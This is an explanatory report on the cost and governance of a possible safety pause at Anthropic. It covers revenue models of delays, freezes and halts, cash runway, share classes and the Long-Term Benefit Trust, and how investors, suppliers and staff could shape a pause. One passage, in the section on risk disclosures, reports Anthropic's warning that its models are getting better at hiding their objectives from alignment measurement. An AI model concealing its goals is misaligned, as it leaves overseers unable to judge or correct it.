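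This is the closest Anthropic has come to withdrawing a model for safety reasons. Any lost revenue is hard to find, even though withdrawing a model should be the quickest way to lose money. The July run-rate wouldn't reflect the loss, because Anthropic calculates it mostly from the last 28 days of sales. Once customers were using the models again, that calculation would have left out the days when the models were unavailable. Revenue earned from April to June is a better measure. It was $11.6 billion, compared with about $11 billion if sales had risen smoothly through the run-rates for April, late May and July.

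This check is crude and would miss a loss of a few hundred million dollars. But if the withdrawal had driven away a large part of Anthropic's customers, it should have left a visible gap. Many customers probably used other Claude models until the two came back, which would have kept most of their spending with Anthropic.

A withdrawal for safety reasons could go worse than the June suspension. Customers could blame the government for the suspension, but they might lose confidence in a model that Anthropic itself had declared unsafe. If its other models had the same problem, Anthropic might have to withdraw them too, leaving customers with no older Claude to use. Even after the restrictions ended, Anthropic warned investors that similar actions could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the final outcome.

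### The quarter when rivals pulled ahead

Anthropic would lose customers during a long pause mainly because competitors could build better models. Something like this happened on a small scale in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked Anthropic's recent models Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that data retention rules put some customers off Fable, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

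Anthropic's quarterly revenue still grew by $5.4 billion (47%) in the third quarter, after growing by $6.9 billion (144%) in the second. The loss from the weaker models depends on how fast revenue would have grown without them. If it would have grown by another $6.9 billion, Anthropic lost about $1.5 billion. If it would have grown by another 144%, Anthropic lost about $11 billion, but no company of this size could sustain that rate for long, so the true figure is probably much nearer $1.5 billion.

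Even the lower estimate of the models' effect on revenue may be too high, because price cuts and perhaps a summer dip in AI use also held revenue down. Anthropic was also buying expensive short-term compute, which it would have had little reason to do if it had too few customers.

The slowdown looks sharper in monthly figures. The run-rate rose by $18 billion between late May and July, but by only about $6 billion between July and the end of September. These numbers come from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that growth was quite slow by the end of the summer. The run-rate then rose by $10 billion in October.

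Investors reacted mildly to the third-quarter news. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets, where people could bet on Anthropic's value before its IPO, fell by only about 4%. He thinks the fall was small because traders already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

The third quarter is the best evidence so far of how customers react when Claude is no longer the favorite, and it suggests that they do not all leave at once. But Anthropic kept releasing models throughout the quarter, so disappointed customers could expect another one soon. They would have much less reason to wait during a long pause in training.

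## What would pauses of different lengths cost?

By the end of 2027, a six-week training delay would cost Anthropic between nothing and $15 billion. A six-month freeze on new models would cost $21 billion to $94 billion. A one-year halt that also took the newest models off sale would cost $63 billion to $117 billion. These are this reference's rough estimates, from a simple model that uses Anthropic's published figures. Most of the cost is profit Anthropic would not earn, rather than money it would have to find, so it could pay its bills for more than two years in all three cases.

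### How the model works

The model has one formula:

*Cost = profit lost on missing sales + payments for idle compute − spending saved*

Suppose Anthropic sells $1 less of Claude because of a pause. Serving those sales would have taken about 15 cents of compute, based on Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026, but Anthropic has already promised to pay for that compute, so it doesn't save the 15 cents. It does save the fee that a cloud marketplace would have kept. Those fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half, or about 17% of revenue, so the model assumes an average saving of 17 cents. The lost dollar of sales therefore costs Anthropic 83 cents.

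The cost of serving customers is uncertain. In June, before the filing came out, PitchBook thought Anthropic's margin on its heaviest business users might be only 15–25%. But this uncertainty hardly affects the result, because a higher serving cost would make the first part of the formula smaller and the second part larger by the same amount, as long as Anthropic has to pay for the compute anyway.

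The formula has no separate cost for idle training chips. Anthropic would pay for them with or without a pause, and the loss from leaving them idle is the next model's sales, which the formula already includes.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sales before the pause | $5.6bn a month | A third of third-quarter revenue |
| Growth without a pause, fast | 13.2% a month | 45% a quarter, slightly below the third quarter's 47% |
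| Growth without a pause, slower | 6% a month | Roughly Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2027 |
| Compute bill | $5.9bn a month to September 2027, then $9.8bn | Signed contracts, with even payments |
| Staff and other fixed costs | $0.6bn a month | Third quarter, without marketplace fees, staff shares and donations |
| Start of the freeze and the halt | 1 January 2027 | Chosen for simplicity |
| Do rivals pause too? | No | All three cases are unilateral pauses |

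The estimates use two growth rates, 13.2% and 6% a month, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without a pause. Sales grew by about 14% in October, so 13.2% a month is believable for a while. Over a year, though, that rate would more than quadruple sales, which very few people expect. At 6% a month, sales would double in a year.

The model starts from third-quarter sales because that is the latest period for which Anthropic has published revenue under standard accounting rules. October's sales were running at about $6.75 billion a month, and starting from that figure would raise every estimate of lost sales by a fifth.

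### Three pauses, month by month

The table shows monthly sales in billions of dollars, with fast growth.

| 2027 | No pause | Six-week training delay | Six-month freeze, no customers lost | One-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| February | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| March | 8.1 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| April | 9.2 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| May | 10.4 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
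| June | 11.8 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| July | 13.3 | 11.8 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| August | 15.1 | 12.5 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| September | 17.1 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| October | 19.3 | 16.1 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| November | 21.9 | 18.2 | 10.4 | 1.2 |
| December | 24.8 | 20.6 | 11.8 | 1.1 |
| Total | 164.6 | 146.4 | 86.6 | 24.1 |
| Sales lost | – | 18.2 | 78.0 | 140.5 |

**The six-week training delay** is the one Anthropic has announced. The estimate assumes that the next Claude model comes out in mid-August instead of on 1 July, though Anthropic has not given a release date. It also assumes that sales stay flat for those six weeks and then grow as before, but six weeks behind plan.

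This gives a loss of $18 billion by December with fast growth and $5 billion with slower growth. Both are probably too high, because Anthropic is still improving its existing models and sales are unlikely to stop growing while customers wait for the next one. The loss could be zero if Anthropic would not have been ready to start in November anyway. A second delay of the same length would roughly double the loss.

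**In the six-month freeze**, Anthropic stops training and releasing new models but keeps selling its existing ones. Sales stay at $5.6 billion a month until the end of June, and growth returns in July. If no customers leave, Anthropic loses about $19 billion in sales during the freeze. The next table adds the effect of customers leaving, again assuming fast growth.

| January to June 2027 | Sales stay flat | Sales fall 3% a month | Sales fall 10% a month |
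|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost | $19.4bn | $22.8bn | $29.4bn |
| Profit lost on them | $16.5bn | $19.4bn | $25.0bn |
| Plus payments for idle serving compute | $2.9bn | $3.4bn | $4.4bn |
| Minus marketplace fees saved | $3.3bn | $3.9bn | $5.0bn |
| Cost during the freeze | $16.1bn | $18.9bn | $24.4bn |
| Monthly sales in June | $5.6bn | $4.7bn | $3.0bn |

Sales would halve in nearly two years if they fell 3% a month, and in less than seven months if they fell 10% a month. The 10% rate is close to the fastest decline suggested by sales of Anthropic's older models. Price cuts could also cause either decline, even if every customer stayed.

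Sales may not fall in the first few months of a pause. They kept growing through the weak third quarter, though Anthropic was still releasing new models then.

Even if 10% of customers leave each month, about two-thirds of the sales lost during the freeze come from missed growth. Losses are much larger after the freeze. If no customers leave, Anthropic loses $19 billion of sales by June and another $59 billion from July to December, because it starts growing again from less than half the level it would have reached without the freeze.

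**The one-year halt** stops new models and withdraws every model that is six months old or less. Those models bring in more than 80% of revenue. If customers moved half of that spending to older Claude models and the rest to competitors, sales would fall by 40% on the first day. They would then fall by 10% a month, because rivals would have a whole year to improve.

The share that customers would move to older models is a guess. Raising it from half to three-quarters lowers the cost of the halt by about $7 billion, and reducing it to a quarter raises the cost by the same amount. The effect is small because rivals pull ahead all year, so most of the sales are lost whatever share moves on the first day.

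The costs by the end of 2027 are as follows.

| Case | Sales lost, fast growth | Cost, fast growth | Sales lost, slower growth | Cost, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | $18bn | $15bn | $5bn | $4bn |
| Six-month freeze, no customers lost | $78bn | $65bn | $25bn | $21bn |
| Six-month freeze, sales fall 3% a month | $90bn | $75bn | $35bn | $29bn |
| Six-month freeze, sales fall 10% a month | $113bn | $94bn | $55bn | $45bn |
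| One-year halt | $140bn | $117bn | $76bn | $63bn |

All of these figures are too low in one respect, because they stop at the end of 2027. Anthropic would still be behind its plan in January 2028, and the losses would continue until it caught up.

### How much cash Anthropic has

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026. The $131 billion in Mowshowitz's account of the filing appears to be the same money. Nolan's figure of $146.6 billion includes a credit line of nearly $15 billion that Anthropic would have to pay back.

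The IPO money came later, so adding it does not double-count anything. With the $117.6 billion from November's share sales, the total is $249.5 billion before bankers' fees and any tax due on staff shares.

The model starts with that amount on 1 January 2027, which assumes that Anthropic roughly breaks even in the last quarter of 2026. The model excludes the accounting charges on convertible notes, which use no cash.

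### How long the cash would last

The cost of a pause differs from the amount Anthropic would draw from its savings. In a six-month freeze with no customers lost, Anthropic would receive about $28 billion from January to June after marketplace fees and pay out about $39 billion. The $11 billion difference would come out of its savings, reducing them by less than 5%.

The harder period begins in October 2027, when the average compute bill rises by two-thirds. Anthropic would then need sales of about $12.5 billion a month to break even, more than twice what it would be selling at the end of the freeze. The table uses the slower, more cautious growth rate.

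| Case | Lowest level of cash if sales grow 6% a month after the pause | When | Cash runs out if sales never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | $237bn | March 2028 | Not before 2031 |
| Six-month freeze, no customers lost | $208bn | July 2028 | Not before 2031 |
| Six-month freeze, sales fall 3% a month | $187bn | October 2028 | January 2030 |
| Six-month freeze, sales fall 10% a month | $126bn | June 2029 | July 2029 |
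| One-year halt | Runs out | September 2029 | June 2029 |

In the last column, sales stay flat or keep falling at the same rate until the money runs out. So even if Anthropic withdrew its newest models tomorrow and its business never recovered, it could pay everything due under its signed contracts for about two and a half years.

Anthropic could afford any of the six-month freezes as long as its sales started growing again afterwards. The one-year halt would cut sales to about $1 billion a month by December 2027, and growth of 6% a month from there would be far too slow for sales to catch up with the bills. At 13.2% a month, Anthropic would survive with about $55 billion left at its lowest point, but it would have to repeat the third quarter's growth for more than a year and a half, with customers who had just watched it withdraw its best products.

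The cash figures also assume that Anthropic signs no new contracts and keeps its equipment spending small. According to Tully, the company spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of 2026. Tully expects it to spend much more now that it is starting to buy its own chips.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the six-month freeze with slower growth and sales falling 3% a month, then changes one assumption at a time.

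| Change | Cost by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | $29bn |
| Sales would have grown 13.2% a month, before and after the freeze | $75bn |
| Sales fall 10% a month during the freeze | $45bn |
| Sales stay flat during the freeze | $21bn |
| Sales start from October's level | $35bn |
| Growth returns three months later, in October | $33bn |
| Training chips replace all short-term compute | $19bn |
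| Compute payments rise over time instead of staying even | $29bn |

The growth that Anthropic would otherwise have had matters most by far, as it did for the invented lab.

The loss of customers comes next, and it matters even more for how long the cash lasts. In the freeze, the cash lasts until at least 2031 if no customers leave, but runs out in 2029 if sales keep falling 10% a month.

Using training chips to serve customers would save up to $10 billion over six months if it let Anthropic stop buying short-term compute, at the third quarter's rate of $5.0 billion a quarter. Anthropic is unlikely to save the full amount because it has already signed for some of that capacity and would still need some of the training chips for research.

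Over a longer pause, the idle training chips could help more by letting Anthropic leave its SpaceX contract. That would save about $3.1 billion a month from June 2027 and make the cash last around seven months longer in the worst freeze, assuming the published payment schedule counts the contract in full. But PitchBook estimated in June that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, mostly for duplicate capacity and for rebuilding Anthropic's systems. Anthropic should pay less than that during a pause, because its idle chips would replace some of the duplicate capacity.

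The timing of the compute payments doesn't change the cost of a pause, because Anthropic owes the same amount either way. It slightly changes how long the cash lasts. If the bills rise by 25% a year, which seems more realistic than even payments, the cash lasts about three months longer in the cases where it runs out. Sean notes that Anthropic pays suppliers only as they deliver capacity, so late data centres would also delay some bills.

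The total Anthropic owes matters more than when the payments fall due. With flat sales, its cash would last into 2031. But Anthropic may also have to pay $150 billion outside its published commitments, and if those payments fell due evenly from 2028 to 2030, it would run out of cash in about October 2029.

### The fall in market value

Investors pay for Anthropic's future profits, so a fall in its share price after a pause would reflect many of the losses already counted in the model. Adding that fall to the model's losses would count the shared losses twice. Anthropic also can't pay suppliers with its market value.

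A low estimate assumes that a pause delays every future dollar of profit but loses none of them. If investors want a return of 12% a year, as PitchBook assumes, a six-month delay makes the company worth 5.5% less. At a market value of about $1.6 trillion, that is $88 billion. A six-week delay would reduce its value by about $22 billion and a one-year delay by about $171 billion.

Shareholders would probably lose more in a unilateral pause, because rivals would take some of the profit for good. The six-month freeze with slower growth and no lost customers leaves sales about 29% below plan from July onwards. Similarly, PitchBook's central forecast for 2030 revenue is 22–28% below the revenue needed to justify the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, and PitchBook values the company at 9–43% less than that valuation. A drop of 9–43% from today's market value would be $144 billion to $690 billion.

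That is the closest thing to a published estimate of what a long pause would cost, although PitchBook was not writing about one. The range is so wide partly because PitchBook also varied Anthropic's profit margins. The lower half of the range is more plausible for a six-month freeze, because Anthropic's growth will almost certainly have slowed by 2030, and being six months behind matters less when a company is growing slowly.

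Anthropic's executives gave estimates in court of the damage from the Pentagon's blacklisting. Those estimates are much smaller than the costs of a freeze, mainly because Anthropic was much smaller then, and because most customers had no need to leave.

### What the model leaves out

Staff might leave during a pause, either to work on the most capable models elsewhere or because their shares have lost value. Anthropic now earns more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). On that average, 100 employees account for more than $660 million a year. Losing 100 senior researchers could cost far more, and they might take what they know to a competitor. But a pause could also help Anthropic keep people who would otherwise resign over safety concerns.

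Raising money would become more expensive too. Anthropic would have to sell about 418 million shares to raise $50 billion at the 3 December share price, or 597 million after a 30% fall. Lenders might also want higher interest, and one extra percentage point on another chip-leasing deal as large as October's $63 billion one would cost $630 million a year. Anthropic has enough cash to put off raising money during a short freeze, but in a long one it would have to raise money when investors trusted it least.

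A pause could also make Anthropic miss the revenue targets on which up to about $20 billion of Google's promised investment depends. That amount would cover Anthropic's bills for roughly two months once the larger payments begin. Anthropic would keep the shares it would have given Google in return, so it would lose less than the full $20 billion.

The model's largest omission instead overstates the net cost of a pause, because it leaves out the benefit of preventing an accident. Suppose an accident would force Anthropic into the one-year halt, which costs $63 billion with slower growth. A freeze that costs $29 billion would then pay for itself only if it made the accident about 47 percentage points less likely. But if the accident would destroy the company, shareholders should accept a freeze that lowers the value of their shares by 5.5% whenever it reduces the chance of that accident by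 more than 5.5 percentage points. Neither calculation includes harm to people outside Anthropic, and preventing that harm is the main reason to pause.

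## Could investors or suppliers stop Anthropic from pausing?

No investor or supplier has enough votes to stop Anthropic from pausing. The seven founders control 50.1% of the general vote, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and Amazon and Google normally can't vote. But investors and suppliers could make a long pause harder by withholding money or chips that Anthropic will want later. Employees could also undo a pause that the founders opposed.

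### Who has the votes

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares, two of which have only one share each.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Shares 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
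| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders choose them. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together these shares probably give the founders roughly another tenth of the vote. Lichtenberg quotes a passage in which Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes would usually not change the result.

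*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more shares doesn't weaken the founders' control, because Class F keeps 50.1% of the votes however many Class A shares exist. Anthropic could therefore raise a lot of new money during a long pause without giving the buyers a majority. If Amazon sold its shares to unrelated investors, the shares would convert to Class A and gain votes, but those votes would still be part of the remaining 49.9%.

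Investors had slightly more formal power before the IPO. In October, holders of voting preferred shares could elect one director, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders now control that seat through the general vote. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help protect them from outside shareholders.

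The founders could lose this protection in two ways. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, it votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so the other shareholders could decide the result. The share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. A pause that badly divided the founders could therefore give the public more influence than one they all supported, but the public could still elect only three of the seven directors.

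### What the Trust can do

The Trust could do more than any investor to start or stop a pause, but only indirectly. Under the registration document, the trustees have no role in setting strategy or in day-to-day management, so they could not order Anthropic to stop training a model. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who agreed.

Investors have no say in who the trustees are. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit. Zinner adds that filling one of the Trust's four board seats requires a further approval, so the Trust may not have a free choice for all four.

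Four of the five trustee positions are filled, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They would probably recognize a reckless financial decision more easily than a dangerous training run.

One of the Trust's four board seats was also vacant in October, which left three directors it had elected and three it had not. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei could win a vote with only the other two directors the Trust had not elected. The Trust can't reliably outvote the founders' side unless it keeps all four seats filled.

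Mowshowitz also concludes from the registration document that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' votes presumably come from their Class E shares, and "overrule" probably means changing or removing the Trust's powers, since the Trust makes no decisions about models for them to reverse. Neither group could do this alone. If the Trust's directors ordered a pause that Amodei thought would ruin the company, he would need the support of the other founders and much of the staff to remove the Trust's powers.

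The documents don't specify who decides in an ordinary case. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law program at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. In practice, management probably decides and the board can object.

### What directors can do at shareholders' expense

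Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have more legal freedom to pause than those of an ordinary company. Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* (July 2026), cited by Gadinis (2026), that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of public benefit corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people.

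Twitter's sale to Elon Musk shows how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Gadinis told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he would run the site badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have given more weight to the site's users.

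Almost any company could easily defend a short delay. Courts rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions, and directors could argue that an accident would cost shareholders far more than six weeks of lost sales. Anthropic's legal form matters more for a pause that leaves shareholders permanently poorer, such as stopping frontier development entirely while rivals continue.

Delaware's statute protects the directors' balancing decision if they were informed and had no personal conflict, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict. A shareholder would therefore find it equally hard to win a case against a pause or against a refusal to pause.

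Only shareholders can sue over this balance. At a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the 3 December closing price, $2 million buys about 16,700 Anthropic shares, so any large investment fund could sue. People harmed by an AI model can't sue on this ground, however little weight the directors gave their interests, although they may have other claims. So the people who can enforce the duty to consider the public are mainly those who would profit from faster growth. A shareholder who wanted more caution could also sue, but would have to meet the same difficult test.

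ABC News notes that the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic. No court has had to decide how much a company worth over a trillion dollars may give up for the public's benefit.

### Could shareholders sue for fraud?

Companies are liable under securities law if they mislead investors, but not merely for making unprofitable decisions. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled that the main anti-fraud rule does not cover unfair treatment of shareholders unless somebody deceived them. Investors suing under that rule must also show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. If the false statement was in the registration document, however, the company is liable even for an honest mistake.

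Anthropic would therefore take a much greater legal risk by hiding a pause than by announcing one. If it postponed a model for six months but kept telling investors the model was on schedule, anyone who bought shares in the meantime might have a good case. If it announced the delay and the share price fell, shareholders would have lost money, but Anthropic would not have deceived them.

Amodei announced the training delay only ten days after the share sale closed. If Anthropic was already planning the delay when it sold the shares, a buyer could argue that the registration document should have mentioned it. But the shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, so someone who had bought at $83 had no loss to claim.

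Anthropic had already warned investors that safety might cost them money. The first page of its registration document mentions the duty to balance investors' interests against other people's. A letter from the founders describes keeping the most capable model off the market until safeguards were ready, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. One risk is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a worry that Anthropic says some of its people share. The company also warns that it may get worse at measuring whether its models are aligned, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives. In November it added a warning, which Rijo quotes, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically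 speeding up progress. Meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules.

Mowshowitz reads the filing very differently. He thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and that it treats slowing AI development mostly as something the whole industry must do together. If he is right, investors would have more reason to be surprised by a long unilateral pause than by a short delay. They would still struggle to prove that Anthropic misled them, because so many of the filing's warnings are explicit.

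The founders' letter creates a legal risk in the other direction. Anthropic sold shares partly on its reputation for caution, so shareholders might be able to sue if its account of that caution turned out to be false. Securities law therefore gives the company a reason not to exaggerate how careful it has been, though it does not make the company careful.

### How investors and suppliers could apply pressure

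Investors would have the most influence when Anthropic needed more of their money. They could demand a lower share price, higher interest, or a date for restarting training. Anthropic currently has enough cash to refuse, since it could pay its bills for more than two years even in the worst pause modeled above. But if the founders expected to need a large new funding round, they would have to consider investors' wishes well before the cash ran out.

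The money that suppliers have promised but not yet paid gives them less influence than before the IPO. Zinner reports that after Google's share purchase, only $10 billion of its conditional financing remains, half the upper limit assumed in the estimates above. AMD may have to buy another $2.5 billion of shares as it delivers its chips and Anthropic puts them to use. Together with Amazon's remaining $15 billion, these commitments total at most $27.5 billion, about a ninth of Anthropic's cash. AMD's purchase could be delayed if Anthropic postponed installing chips during a pause.

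The stock market listing also gave Anthropic many more potential investors. This should make the company less dependent on Google and Amazon, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. A large backer can negotiate conditions privately, while public shareholders can do little more than sell their shares.

There is little evidence so far that investors have punished Anthropic for its mission. Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had suggested that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation. Founder control doesn't usually put investors off either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. But Anthropic's investors were buying into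 a company that was growing very fast, and they might behave differently if it stopped growing.

Suppliers could apply pressure through the chips that Anthropic hasn't ordered yet. Most of its contracts are firm, so a pause would not by itself let suppliers take back the capacity it has already bought. But Anthropic will need much more if it grows as forecasters expect, and a supplier with too few chips could offer them first to a developer that was still training. Anthropic might then finish a six-month pause and wait another year for the capacity it needs. That risk would make its managers reluctant to pause even if no supplier threatened them.

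SpaceX could act sooner, because it can give notice on its agreements in early 2027 and might want the chips back for its own AI models.

Zinner warns that having contractual rights is not evidence that suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic. No published contract or press account shows a supplier objecting to a delay. But a supplier would probably object in private, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

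### Staff and quarterly results

Employees may be able to put more pressure on Anthropic than its shareholders can. The best evidence is from OpenAI, whose board used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff rebelled, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed the episode on a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so it was not a failed attempt to pause AI. But it shows that employees can defeat a board that has followed its own rules. AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who can quickly find other jobs.

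Employees would probably react differently depending on who ordered the pause. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the November delay himself, and there are no reports of a revolt, even though the company is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. If the Trust's directors imposed a pause against his wishes, the staff could side with him, as OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive, Altman. The founders and employees might then also use their formal power to overrule the Trust.

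Shares give employees a reason to oppose a pause, but also a reason to stay at the company during one, because their shares could regain value. Employees also have special voting shares, which Rijo found they lose if they join a competitor. This might make them a little more loyal, but those shares carry only a vote and have no financial value.

Anthropic's executives must also now publish results every quarter, which could distort their decisions about a pause. A training delay this winter would hardly affect the next quarter's results, but it might reduce sales for several quarters from next summer. An accident that the delay prevented would never appear in the accounts. Executives who wanted to show steady growth could easily keep postponing a pause until a problem became obvious.

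Public shareholders can't vote the founders out over a bad quarter, so their pressure would come mainly through the share price, the value of the staff's pay and the cost of raising money. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, which suggests the pressure was not overwhelming. But it hasn't yet reported a quarter in which a safety decision clearly reduced sales.

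### Does founder control make a pause more likely?

The optimistic view is that Anthropic's founders have unusual freedom to pause. Nobody can outvote them on general matters, the law allows them to accept losses for the public's sake, and the company has enough cash to survive a bad year or two. A typical chief executive who halted the company's main product might soon face shareholders trying to replace the board, but Amodei wouldn't as long as the founders and the Trust supported him.

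The pessimistic view starts from the same facts. Founder control removes outsiders who might demand a pause as well as those who might object to one. The decision is left to seven people whose shares are worth about $29 billion each, before the donations they have promised. Mowshowitz reads their core business plan as building AI that helps build better AI, which a long pause would interrupt. The founders may also sincerely believe that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, which could discourage a pause more than the money does.

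The pessimistic view seems stronger for long pauses and the optimistic one for short ones. A six-week delay would do the founders little harm and fits their plan, but a year without new models would threaten it. The voting rights that protect the founders from investors would also protect them from anyone who thought the plan was dangerous.

Critics also say the prospectus allows Anthropic to be careful but doesn't require it to be. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The directors could satisfy the law by weighing the public's interests and deciding that more growth would serve the public best.

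Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee in the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The documents Anthropic published for its IPO don't explicitly give that power to any comparable committee.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a fixed rule might force the wrong decision, since nobody can describe every dangerous model in advance. Gadinis argues that the company writes its own rules partly because it understands the technology better than regulators do. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos also shows that it sometimes acts cautiously when the law doesn't require it. And it is unclear whether OpenAI's committee offers better protection, because its members might not use their power to stop a release.

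This is a good argument for giving Anthropic discretion, but it doesn't address the worry about who exercises it. Frazier describes the choice of trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the first ones. A committee with explicit power to stop a release would at least make it clear who was responsible for that decision.

Gadinis thinks Anthropic is weakest at monitoring and reporting its own failures. In the corporate scandals he lists, from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problems well before outsiders did. The trustees take no part in running Anthropic, so they would probably rely on its managers and staff to tell them that a model was dangerous enough to justify a pause.

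## Is it money or rivals that keeps Anthropic from promising to pause?

Both money and rivals probably keep Anthropic from promising to pause, and they are hard to separate because pausing alone would cost Anthropic money largely by letting rivals overtake it. February's investors probably did not force the company to drop its promise, but Anthropic's own explanations suggest that cost played some part in the decision.

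### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February, twelve days after it announced a $30 billion funding round. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the new policy, Anthropic argued at more length that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stops while the rest continue, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would become less able to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept the passage almost word for word when it revised the policy in July.

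Anthropic also gave practical reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and politicians had become more interested in growth than in safety rules. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve on its own. The research organization RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

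The old promise was weaker than it looked, because it already depended on rivals, at least in principle. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research institute GovAI, that from the second version of the policy onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. But Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

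Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

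Neither situation looks likely to arise soon. Amodei thinks the top US developers usually catch up with each other within months, so Anthropic will rarely be sure of a long lead. The other situation can't arise if even one competitor is careless.

### What would each explanation predict?

Some people say Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it had become too expensive, while Anthropic says that keeping it would have made the world less safe. Its leaders may sincerely believe the safety argument, but find it easier to believe because it lets the company keep growing.

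| | Money | Rivals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| When would Anthropic drop the promise? | When keeping it began to look expensive | When it became clear that others would not follow | When both happened |
| Which lone delays would it accept? | Cheap ones | Ones too short to lose its place | Ones that are cheap and short |
| What would it do with a long lead? | Keep going | Slow down | Slow down a little, and doubt that the lead was safe |
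| Would it join a shared pause? | Only if the pause protected its profits | Yes, even at a high cost | It would prefer a slower pace to a stop |
| Would it make binding promises that don't affect the race? | As few as possible | Yes | Some |

We would learn the most from the third and fourth rows, because a long lead or a shared pause would remove most of the safety argument for continuing while leaving a lot of money at stake. Neither has been tested, and most of the evidence we have fits more than one column.

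### Did the funding round cause the change?

The idea for the change was much older than the funding round, although the timing looks suspicious. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who says staff could read early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025, more than a year before the round. Drafts close to the final version had been circulating widely for at least three months. The board approved the change only shortly before Anthropic announced it.

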